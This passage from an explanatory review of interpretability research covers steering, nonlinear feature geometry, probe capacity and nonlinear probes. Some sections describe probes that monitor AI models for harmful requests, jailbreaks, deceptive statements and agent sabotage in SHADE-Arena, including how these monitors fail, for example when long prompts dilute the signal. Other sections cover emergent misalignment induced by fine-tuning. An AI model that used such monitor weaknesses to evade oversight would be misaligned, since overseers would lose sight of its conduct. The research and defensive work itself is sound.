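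The logit lens succeeded partly because Billa measured steering by the probability of a particular next token, which the model computes with the same output matrix that the logit lens uses. The rule may not hold for a behaviour that needs further computation. Function vectors work best in early and middle layers and lose their effect in late ones, because enough layers must remain to perform the task. Steering towards "Paris" in Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, worked at layer 22 of 26 but not at layer 13, because a vector for an answer has to match the output layer.

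Billa also found that larger Pythia models were somewhat easier to steer, although most of the concepts still did not respond. Between the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average effect on the target token's probability grew from 0.011 to 0.037. Both linear accessibility and the number of steerable concepts levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters.

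### Why a trigger need not be the normal mechanism

Suppose a model gives harmful answers whenever the sum of two internal signals, a and b, exceeds 1. Both are zero in the original model, and fine-tuning raises a to 0.2 and b to 1.1. Adding 1.5 to a in the original model triggers harmful answers, so steering along the direction for a is sufficient to produce the behaviour. But b contributes most of the sum in the fine-tuned model, and ablating a there still leaves a sum of 1.1, so the harmful answers continue.

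Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct show a gap of this kind. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after the speaker was described as reckless and after the speaker was described as careful. The differences in activations gave a subspace, which is a small set of directions. Nadaf then added or removed this subspace at different times.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
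|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning while removing the subspace | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning while removing a random subspace | 27.5% |
| Adding the subspace to the original model, at the highest strength in the planned range | 45.4% |

Adding the subspace caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did, and a random vector of the same length caused none. But when Nadaf removed the subspace from the fine-tuned model as it answered, misalignment fell by only 36%, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. The remaining misalignment may come through other routes, or the ablation may have been too weak, and Nadaf cannot tell which.

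Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its score for reproducing the trained behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The intervention may therefore have blocked the learning itself, not just its spread to other topics, so the result may not be the stronger evidence of necessity that it appears to be. Nadaf measured only one model, and in Nadaf's fine-tunes, models trained on educational code were misaligned at least as often as those trained on insecure code, contrary to what Betley and colleagues originally found.

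An intervention during training can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to training compensating for the constant steering. They ran each condition only once, but the result is a reason not to treat steering and ablation as interchangeable.

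Similar directions can also come from different components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether separately fine-tuned models use the same attention heads to produce their misalignment. The evidence is more complete for in-context learning, where adding function vectors triggers the corresponding tasks and ablating the heads that carry them damages performance on ordinary prompts. But the vector only selects a task, so a description of the mechanism would also have to explain the later computation that performs it.

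## Which features cannot be read from a single direction?

Steering and ablation usually treat a feature as one direction, so each activation gets a single number for that feature. Some properties do not fit this description. They may need several numbers, have values that lie along a curve, or depend on a combination of features that no linear probe can read.

| Why one direction is not enough | Example | What a linear probe can still do |
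|---|---|---|
| The property has several dimensions | The location of a city, with one direction for latitude and another for longitude | Read each coordinate |
| The values lie along a curve | Days of the week, arranged in a circle | Identify each day, but not place the days on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| The property depends on a combination | Whether exactly one of two features is present | Nothing useful, unless the model has already computed the combination |

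Suppose a model places the seven days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Projecting onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly. A similar probe works for each of the other days. But a linear regression that predicts the number of the day, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the scale. A researcher who tried only the regression might wrongly conclude that the model represents days imprecisely.

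### Days and months on a circle

Any two one-dimensional features together form a two-dimensional one, so finding a two-dimensional feature does not contradict the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for features that cannot be split up. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. A circle cannot be split in either way, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, and both coordinates are nonzero at most points.

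Using sparse autoencoders, the team found circles for the days of the week and the months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the 20th century in GPT-2. Real activations never satisfy the definition exactly, so the team scored how close each candidate came. GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups of directions. The team found few other examples it could interpret, and it does not know whether such features are rare or its method missed them.

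Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 arranges the days and months in circles but does no better than guessing on calendar problems, so the representation can exist in a model that cannot calculate with it. The two larger models can solve these problems, but they fail when the same problems are written as plain arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

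The researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point with Thursday's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about Thursday. It usually worked better than copying only the five directions in which the activations varied most. That comparison somewhat favours the circle, because copying the five directions left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest may still have carried information about Monday.

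Two further tests suggest that the circle is not just an artefact of the fitting. When the team moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" also produced activations shifted towards Sunday, as we would expect if the circle represents time rather than seven unrelated labels.

The choice of plane also mattered. At layer 8 of Mistral, a circle fitted with labels made the new answer score 2.58 above the old one on average, compared with 2.01 for the plane the sparse autoencoder found without labels. When the team applied both to layer 6, the fitted circle had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's plane still gave 2.32. A probe that fits one layer best may therefore depend on details that are absent two layers away.

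### Adding numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more complicated curve for numbers. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the problems correctly. They model the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

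where C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. The first entry rises steadily with a, and each pair of cosine and sine goes around a circle once every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalized helix.

Much like decimal digits, the short periods distinguish neighbouring numbers, while the long period and the line give a number's approximate size. Going from 36 to 37 moves the activation by 36 degrees on the circle with period 10 but by only 3.6 degrees on the circle with period 100. Going from 27 to 37 returns it to the same place on the three circles with shorter periods and moves it by 36 degrees on the circle with period 100.

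The test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run the model on one problem, replace the activation for a with the helix's fitted value for another number, and measure how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The table compares the helix with other approximations, including a polynomial in a and the nine directions in which the activations vary most.

| Task | Whole activation | Nine main directions | Helix | Polynomial |
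|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect and beats the nine main directions. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplication and division, the original helix does worse than the main directions, and for division a polynomial does just as well as the helix. The helix therefore describes well how GPT-J represents numbers for addition, but it probably does not capture everything the model represents about them.

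Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J adds:

1. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

This resembles the circular algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in small transformers trained on modular addition. The main gap is in the second step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the blocks use trigonometric identities there, but they could not isolate the computation. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb in individual neurons rather than with one algorithm, and the evidence from Llama is consistent with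 a mixture of the two.

Linear probes can read every coordinate of the helix if the researcher trains them on the right sines and cosines. A probe trained to predict a itself could also do well because of the straight component, but it would reveal little about the circles. The circles matter more for addition, since the effect falls only from 7.21 to 6.83 without the straight component.

### Counting characters in a line

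A model that writes text in lines of fixed width has to count characters to place the line breaks, although its input consists of tokens of varying length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied this task in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model represents the count on feature manifolds, which are curved sets of activations that take up only a few dimensions, and that attention heads "twist" these manifolds.

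A curve can hold many distinguishable values without very long vectors. If a hundred counts were spaced one unit apart on a line, the extremes would be about 50 units from the middle. With the same spacing around a circle, every count would be about 16 units from the centre. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest a related reason for the helix. Their preliminary results indicate that GPT-J would add much less accurately if it used only the straight component, which is noisy.

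Twisting can let an attention head compare the number of characters so far, n, with the width of the line, w. Suppose n sits at the angle cn on a circle and w sits at the angle cw on a matching circle. Their dot product is then cos(c(n − w)), which is highest when the line is full. Rotating one of the circles moves this peak, for example to five characters before the end. Attention scores are dot products, so a head that rotates its inputs in this way could detect the approaching end of a line at any width. This simplifies what the heads in Haiku might do, but it shows why a direction for the count alone would not be enough.

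Curved representations appear in models from more than one company, including large models. According to Lee and colleagues, Lei and Cooper found a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up on line breaks, reports that size alone does not determine how well open models handle the task. Nobody seems to have measured how such a curve changes across the sizes of one model family, which would show whether the curve forms before the related ability or at the same time.

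### A property that no line can separate

Linear probes work on circles and helices once the researcher has chosen suitable targets, but the exclusive-or of two features is different. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for the first and second features, each equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent, and suppose the model represents each feature along its own direction. Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of the features is present.

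| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Product x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No linear probe can give a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b that is positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The two positive scores would add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so would the two negative scores, so the same sum would have to be both positive and negative. If the four cases are equally common, the best dividing line gets three of them right, and logistic regression gives all four a probability of 0.5.

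Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate makes the exclusive-or linearly decodable, as the last column shows. An MLP block can compute something close to this product. If it writes the result to the residual stream, the accuracy of a linear probe rises from chance to 100% in the next layer, even though the activations before the block already contained all the information.

A failure of this kind is consistent with even the strong form of the hypothesis, because both features lie along directions and their exclusive-or is a property the researcher chose to ask about. It would be a counterexample only if the model itself used the exclusive-or and represented it in some way other than along a direction.

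### The Othello board and the wrong variable

A researcher can create an exclusive-or by accident through the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the board from the activations of a small GPT-style model trained on Othello moves when the stones were labelled "mine" and "yours". Li and colleagues, who trained the model in 2022, had labelled the stones "black" and "white" and needed a nonlinear probe, so the model had appeared to store the board nonlinearly.

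The two labellings differ by an exclusive-or. A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. If the model has one direction for ownership and another for whose turn it is, a linear probe for colour has to separate the same four points as in the table above.

The 62–75% accuracy that linear probes reached for colour may not mean that the model partly represents colour. Players fill the 64 squares gradually, so about 48% of them are empty on average over a full game, and the relabelling does not affect those. If the probes also had to label empty squares, a probe could reach about 74% accuracy by identifying those squares and guessing the colour of every stone.

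A failed linear probe can therefore mean the researcher chose the wrong variable. Before concluding that a model stores something nonlinearly, it makes sense to try other descriptions of the same facts, especially relative ones, such as a position counted from the end of a line instead of the beginning. But a researcher who is free to redefine the feature after every failure can always avoid a negative result, which also makes the weak form of the hypothesis hard to refute. A new description is more convincing if it also works on fresh data and if adding its direction to the activations changes the model's moves in the expected way.

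### Codes that use magnitude

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code that differs more deeply from the linear picture. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. Such a network reads one token at a time and has to keep the whole sequence in a single vector. Some small networks learned to give each position in the sequence its own order of magnitude rather than its own direction.

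A one-dimensional example shows why this defeats a linear probe. Suppose a network stores two tokens, each either +1 or −1, as

h = x₁ + 0.1x₂

| h | First token x₁ | Second token x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.1 | +1 | +1 |

The sign of h gives the first token. The second token alternates as h increases, so no single threshold on h can determine it. A decoder has to identify the first token, subtract its contribution from h, and then check the sign of the remainder. With more tokens, it must repeat this process for each additional one. The researchers do not compare their networks with an example this simple, but they conclude that the features in the learned codes cannot be found in separate linear subspaces.

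Csordás and colleagues tested this account by learning a scaling factor for each position and using these factors to change individual tokens in the stored sequence. The results indicate that the smallest networks had only the magnitude code, while larger ones had linear representations.

This result may not apply to large transformers. Transformers keep a separate residual stream at every token position and can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions, so they have less need to pack a sequence into one vector. Interference from other features would also easily mask a component 100 times smaller than the rest. And if larger recurrent networks already have linear representations, the magnitude code may be a solution for networks with too few dimensions. The study shows that training can produce such codes, but it gives little reason to expect them in a language model with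 thousands of dimensions.

This result also shows that comparing probes across network sizes can be misleading. A linear probe would find the stored tokens in the larger networks but miss some of them in the smallest. Memory could then appear to emerge with scale, even though the small networks also store the sequence in a form that the probe cannot read.

### How many features can linear probes read?

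Even when every feature has its own direction, linear probes can reliably read only a limited number of features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each of these strengths from the activation, up to a small error ε.

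Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. The number of dimensions d that a model needs then depends on the decoder:

| Decoder | Dimensions, up to constant factors |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear | k² log m are enough, and at least (k² / log k) · log(m/k) are necessary |

The result for nonlinear decoding comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements, while the result for linear decoding is new. In both cases, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions. With linear decoding and a fixed k, doubling the number of dimensions roughly squares the number of possible features. This supports superposition, at least as a mathematical possibility.

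Linear and nonlinear decoding differ in how many features can be active together. For a billion possible features, raising the number of active features, k, from 10 to 100 multiplies the dimensions in the nonlinear formula by about 9 and those in the linear formula, k² log m, by 100. A linear readout picks up interference from every other active feature, and in the worst case these errors all add up. To keep their total below ε, each one must stay below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of around 1/√d, so d has to grow with k². A nonlinear decoder avoids this by searching for the small set of features that together reproduce the activation, which accounts for the interference between them.

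The bound for linear decoding applies when every combination of k features must be readable. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of k, so a model could need fewer dimensions if occasional mistakes are acceptable. The constants are also unknown, so the theorem does not give the number of features that a model with, say, 4,096 dimensions holds.

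Garg and colleagues show that adding a constant and applying a monotonic function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, does not improve the scaling. Such a function never reverses the order of two scores, so it cannot separate examples that the linear score has mixed up. A single neuron of this type in the next layer therefore has the same limit as a linear probe.

The same framework also explains why the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). These directions are not perpendicular, so projecting onto the "cat" direction also picks up happiness. The probe (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The direction that reads a feature can even be almost perpendicular to the one that represents it, although this requires long vectors.

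### Which versions of the hypothesis survive?

The circles, helices and magnitude codes are counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the network uses these features and none of them is a single direction. They are much weaker evidence against other versions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. Some of these claims are consistent with the counterexamples.

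| Version | Days on a circle | Magnitude code |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is one direction (strong form) | False | False |
| Some features are directions (weak form) | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A relation is a constant displacement between activations | False for "the next day" | Not tested |
| A linear function of the activation reads the property | True for each day, false for the day's number | False in the two-token example |
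| Each feature has its own low-dimensional linear subspace | True | False |

The displacement version fails for days of the week. If adding a vector v always led to the next day, adding it seven times would lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7v, and therefore v, would be zero. Rotating by a seventh of a turn does work, and a rotation is a linear map. A steering vector for "the next day" would therefore fail, but a steering matrix could succeed.

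Yao and colleagues consider the circles compatible with linearity because a feature can be a plane instead of a line. Engels and colleagues have come to a similar view. They describe their circles as linear because each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as nonlinear only because this subspace has more than one dimension. They propose describing superposition as a sum of low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces, instead of the usual sum of single directions.

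The group action in the title is a set of transformations that count only as changes of description, such as choosing different coordinates for the activations. A claim should remain true under all of them. If we allow any invertible linear map, a circle can become an ellipse, so the claim that the days form a circle is no longer meaningful. It remains true that the days lie in a plane and in the right order around a closed curve. Researchers who compare the shapes of curves between models or layers therefore have to say how they measure lengths and angles.

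Lee and colleagues call for more specific claims and propose a testable definition. For a given model, layer and dataset, a feature counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an average error within a chosen tolerance.

The days of the week could meet the survey's own definition of a linear representation, although the survey lists them as a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the feature is which of the seven days the text mentions, a linear function can predict it from a circle without error, but if the feature is a number from 1 to 7, the best linear function leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Comparisons across model sizes also need to specify how the feature is defined, because two studies of the same circle could otherwise reach opposite conclusions about whether a model represents the days linearly.

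## Do nonlinear probes find more, and what does a better score prove?

A nonlinear probe can learn combinations of features that no linear probe can read, such as an exclusive-or. Nonlinear probes often score higher, but many comparisons change more than the type of function. Some newer probes also read more tokens or layers, and they can have a few hundred times as many parameters. Any of these differences can raise the score. The probe may also compute a property that the model itself never computed.

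### What each design adds

The simplest nonlinear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer. Leaving out constants, it computes

s = w · ReLU(Wz)

where z is the activation, W is a matrix and w is a vector. Because ReLU sets negative sums to zero, the effect of one dimension on the score can depend on the values of the others, which is impossible in a linear probe.

A polynomial probe gets such interactions by multiplying dimensions together. The obvious version has a separate weight for every pair and triple of dimensions, but the 5,376 dimensions of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 29 million weights for pairs and 155 billion for triples. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, use a much smaller form:

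P(z) = w₀ + w₁ · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each degree k from 2 to 5, the probe projects the activation onto 64 learned directions uₖᵣ, raises each projection to the power k, and adds the results with weights λₖᵣ. The full probe has about 1.4 million parameters for Gemma, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. Squaring a projection is enough to multiply dimensions together. For example, (z₁ − z₂)² contains the term −2z₁z₂, and the whole square equals the exclusive-or of z₁ and z₂ when each is 0 or 1.

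Oldfield and colleagues train the terms in stages. They fit the linear probe and freeze it, then fit the quadratic term to improve its predictions and freeze that, and continue up to degree 5. The probe can then stop after any term, so they call it a truncated polynomial classifier. With a cut-off of 0.1, for instance, it stops as soon as the predicted probability of harm is below 0.1 or above 0.9. With early stopping, the probe often performed as well as the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

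These probes need a single vector for the whole prompt, often the average over its tokens. An attention probe instead learns which tokens should count:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · yᵢ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j, or the output of an MLP applied to it. The vector v scores each token, and q determines that score's weight in the total. Most attention probes sum several heads of this form.

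Two further designs combine layers as well as tokens. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, test an "early-fusion covariance" probe, which joins the activations from six layers at each token and reduces them to 64 numbers. It then computes the covariance matrix of these numbers, which measures how they vary together across tokens. After slight smoothing, the probe takes the square root of this matrix, S, and calculates 256 bilinear terms of the form aᵀSb, where a and b are learned vectors. A linear classifier combines these terms with 64 averages from a separate projection. The other design, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

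### More flexibility with the same input

Oldfield and colleagues gave every probe the same vector, the average activation over a prompt's tokens at one layer, so their comparison isolates the effect of nonlinearity. They used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, with about 87,000 prompts for training and 1,700 for testing. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

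| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 base, 30 billion | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe scores higher than the linear probe on all four models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points. With 1,700 test prompts, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Testing all the probes on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, but the smallest differences could still be chance. The linear probe therefore already captures most of what these probes can read about harmfulness from the average activation.

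The polynomial's advantage was somewhat larger, at 0.5 to 2.1 points, on prompts held out from the training set, which resemble the training data more closely than the test set does. For Qwen3, the advantage was 1.85 points on these prompts but 0.04 on the test set. In Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on two types of harm, social stereotypes and the misuse of individuals' private information.

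Oldfield and colleagues also applied the Gemma probes, without retraining, to two datasets with different kinds of text and different standards for what counts as harmful.

| Probe | ToxicChat: harmful caught | ToxicChat: harmless flagged | OpenAI moderation: harmful caught | OpenAI moderation: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 85.4% | 32.6% |
| MLP with early exits | 82.8% | 10.1% | 89.7% | 34.5% |
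| Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 90.0% | 32.0% |

On both datasets, the polynomial caught more harmful prompts than the linear probe and flagged fewer harmless ones. Changing the linear probe's decision threshold could not produce both improvements, so the polynomial separates the prompts better. On the OpenAI data, the MLP caught more harmful prompts but also flagged more harmless ones. Lowering the linear probe's threshold would also increase both, so the MLP's result is less clear. These results come from one layer of one model, but they suggest that the benefit of nonlinearity can persist when the dataset changes.

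### Choosing among a million tokens

The choice of tokens can matter far more than the choice of function. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and set the decision thresholds on other short prompts. The tests included cyberattack requests buried in huge amounts of code, as well as harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

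| Probe | Short attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 2.4% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

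The two linear probes are trained identically and differ only in how they combine token scores when used. Switching from an average to a moving average cut the share of missed jailbreaks (attacks disguised to get past a model's safeguards) from 70.5% to 3.0%, while both probes flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. The information was linearly decodable at individual tokens, but averaging had hidden it. But the moving average caused many more false alarms on long prompts and on harmless conversations about security.

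Attention can fail on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the weight of the one that reveals the attack. Suppose that token's attention score q · y is 8 higher than every other token's. Its weight before normalisation is then e⁸, or about 2,981, times that of any other token. It gets 75% of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million. Taking the maximum over tokens avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely, because one harmless token with an extreme score can get the whole prompt flagged. One probe that used maxima in 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Averaging over ten-token windows before taking the maximum reduces both problems.

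Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, so it had originally failed because it generalised poorly, not because it lacked capacity. This training took 22 times the resources.

We can't tell from this comparison exactly how much nonlinearity contributed, because the attention probes pass each activation through an MLP first, and the main results include no MLP probe that averages over tokens. The attention probes missed 8.6–10.0% of short attacks and the linear probes missed 11.4–13.7%, so any benefit of nonlinearity on these attacks is small compared with the effects of pooling.

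The ranking of probes also depends on how much each kind of error counts. Kramár and colleagues report a total error of 6.2% for the linear probe that averages and 8.6% for the one that uses a moving average. These totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the paper gives the weight as 5. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 12.3% and 8.5%, which reverses the order. The windowed attention probe beats both with either weight.

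### Reading six layers at once

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false, using about 153,000 transcripts. The table gives the AUROC on held-out transcripts from the same dataset.

| Probe | Input | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Nemotron-3 Ultra, 550 billion | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, one layer | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.923 |
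| MLP | One token, one layer | 0.956 | 0.982 | 0.917 |
| Covariance | Last two turns, six layers | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Axial | Last two turns, six layers | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The first two rows differ only in the function, and the MLP scores 0.03 higher than the linear probe on Qwen and 0.01 higher on Nemotron. It scores slightly lower on Kimi K3, but these settings were tuned on Qwen, and the best settings for Kimi raised its score to 0.946. The covariance and axial probes score much higher than either, but they change both the function and the input. The study has no linear probe that reads the same tokens and layers, so we cannot say how much of their advantage comes from nonlinearity.

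The table probably exaggerates the gap. The linear and MLP figures are averages over six probes at different layers, and combining those probes could give a better score than the average. The linear probes may also have needed more training. They did best at the highest learning rate tested, and their loss was still falling as the rate increased.

The designs scored closer together on different data from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent performs a task while secretly pursuing another. When the team averaged the single-layer probes' scores across layers, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on the larger models, except on Kimi K3, where the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, the MLPs 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. With thresholds that flagged at most 1% of harmless steps, the covariance probe caught the most sabotage on the largest Qwen model, but the linear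 probes caught the most on Nemotron-3 Ultra. An advantage of 0.07 on familiar data therefore did not reliably carry over to new situations.

### When the probe computes the property

The data from Hollinsworth and colleagues also show why a better score can be hard to interpret. About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to existing material. In one group, for example, the assistant first answers a question honestly or dishonestly and then has to say whether its answer was accurate. The final reply is false if the first answer was honest and the assistant says "No", or if that answer was dishonest and the assistant says "Yes", so whether the reply is false is an exclusive-or of two simpler facts.

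A linear probe can detect the falsehood only if the model has already combined the two facts, whereas a flexible probe could find them separately and combine them itself. The linear probes' high scores suggest that the models do much of the combining, but the flexible probes' higher scores do not show that the models do more of it.

Suppose a model's activation encodes the last digits of two numbers, but the model cannot multiply. The last digit of the product depends only on these two digits, so an MLP probe can learn the answer for all 100 pairs. It will then correctly predict the last digit of 4,137 × 528, even if it has never seen those numbers, because it has learned that 7 and 8 give 6. Testing on new numbers would not reveal that the probe is computing the answer rather than the model, but testing on pairs of last digits missing from the training data might.

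This matters especially for emergent capabilities, because the same probe would score 100% on both a small model that fails at multiplication and a large one that succeeds. A researcher might conclude that the small model already had the ability, when the probe was doing the multiplication. Selectivity, the comparison with random labels, may not reveal this error, because a probe that has learned a real rule could still be poor at memorising random labels.

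### Matching almost any network to almost any algorithm

Interventions test what a model does with its activations, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that they have the same problem as nonlinear probes if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex.

Their main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this first determines the order of the names. If the second name is the giver, as here, it answers with the first name. If the first name is the giver, it answers with the second. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable "order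 of names". The test has five steps:

1. Run the network on two sentences and save an activation from each at the same layer.
2. Apply φ to both activations.
3. Copy the numbers for the variable from the second list into the first.
4. Apply the inverse of φ to get a new activation, and let the network finish its computation on the first sentence from there.
5. Check whether the answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same change to its variable.

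The share of matching answers is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually train φ to maximise it and restrict φ to an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation space. With this restriction, the test replaces the part of the activation that lies in a particular linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues also allowed φ to be nonlinear, using reversible neural networks.

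They prove that if φ is unrestricted, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Pimentel, who co-wrote the paper, had already used the first condition in the proof that BERT's activations contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

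Roughly, the result holds because each activation identifies its input, so φ can act as a lookup table that writes the variable's value in one place and the input's identity in another. Copying the variable from a different input may then create a combination that no real input produces. The map can turn this combination into any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the required answer. The perfect match therefore comes from how φ was constructed and isn't evidence of how the network normally solves the task.

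Training may not find such a map even though the proof shows that one exists, so the team tested this on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the name task. With random weights, the models could not do the task at all, but trained nonlinear maps still reached 100% accuracy at every size. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives correct answers.

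The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. With the most complex map, a reversible network of eight layers, accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, so it could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. Simpler nonlinear maps reached perfect accuracy only later in training. Accuracy with the linear map followed the model's own accuracy most closely but was sometimes higher, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

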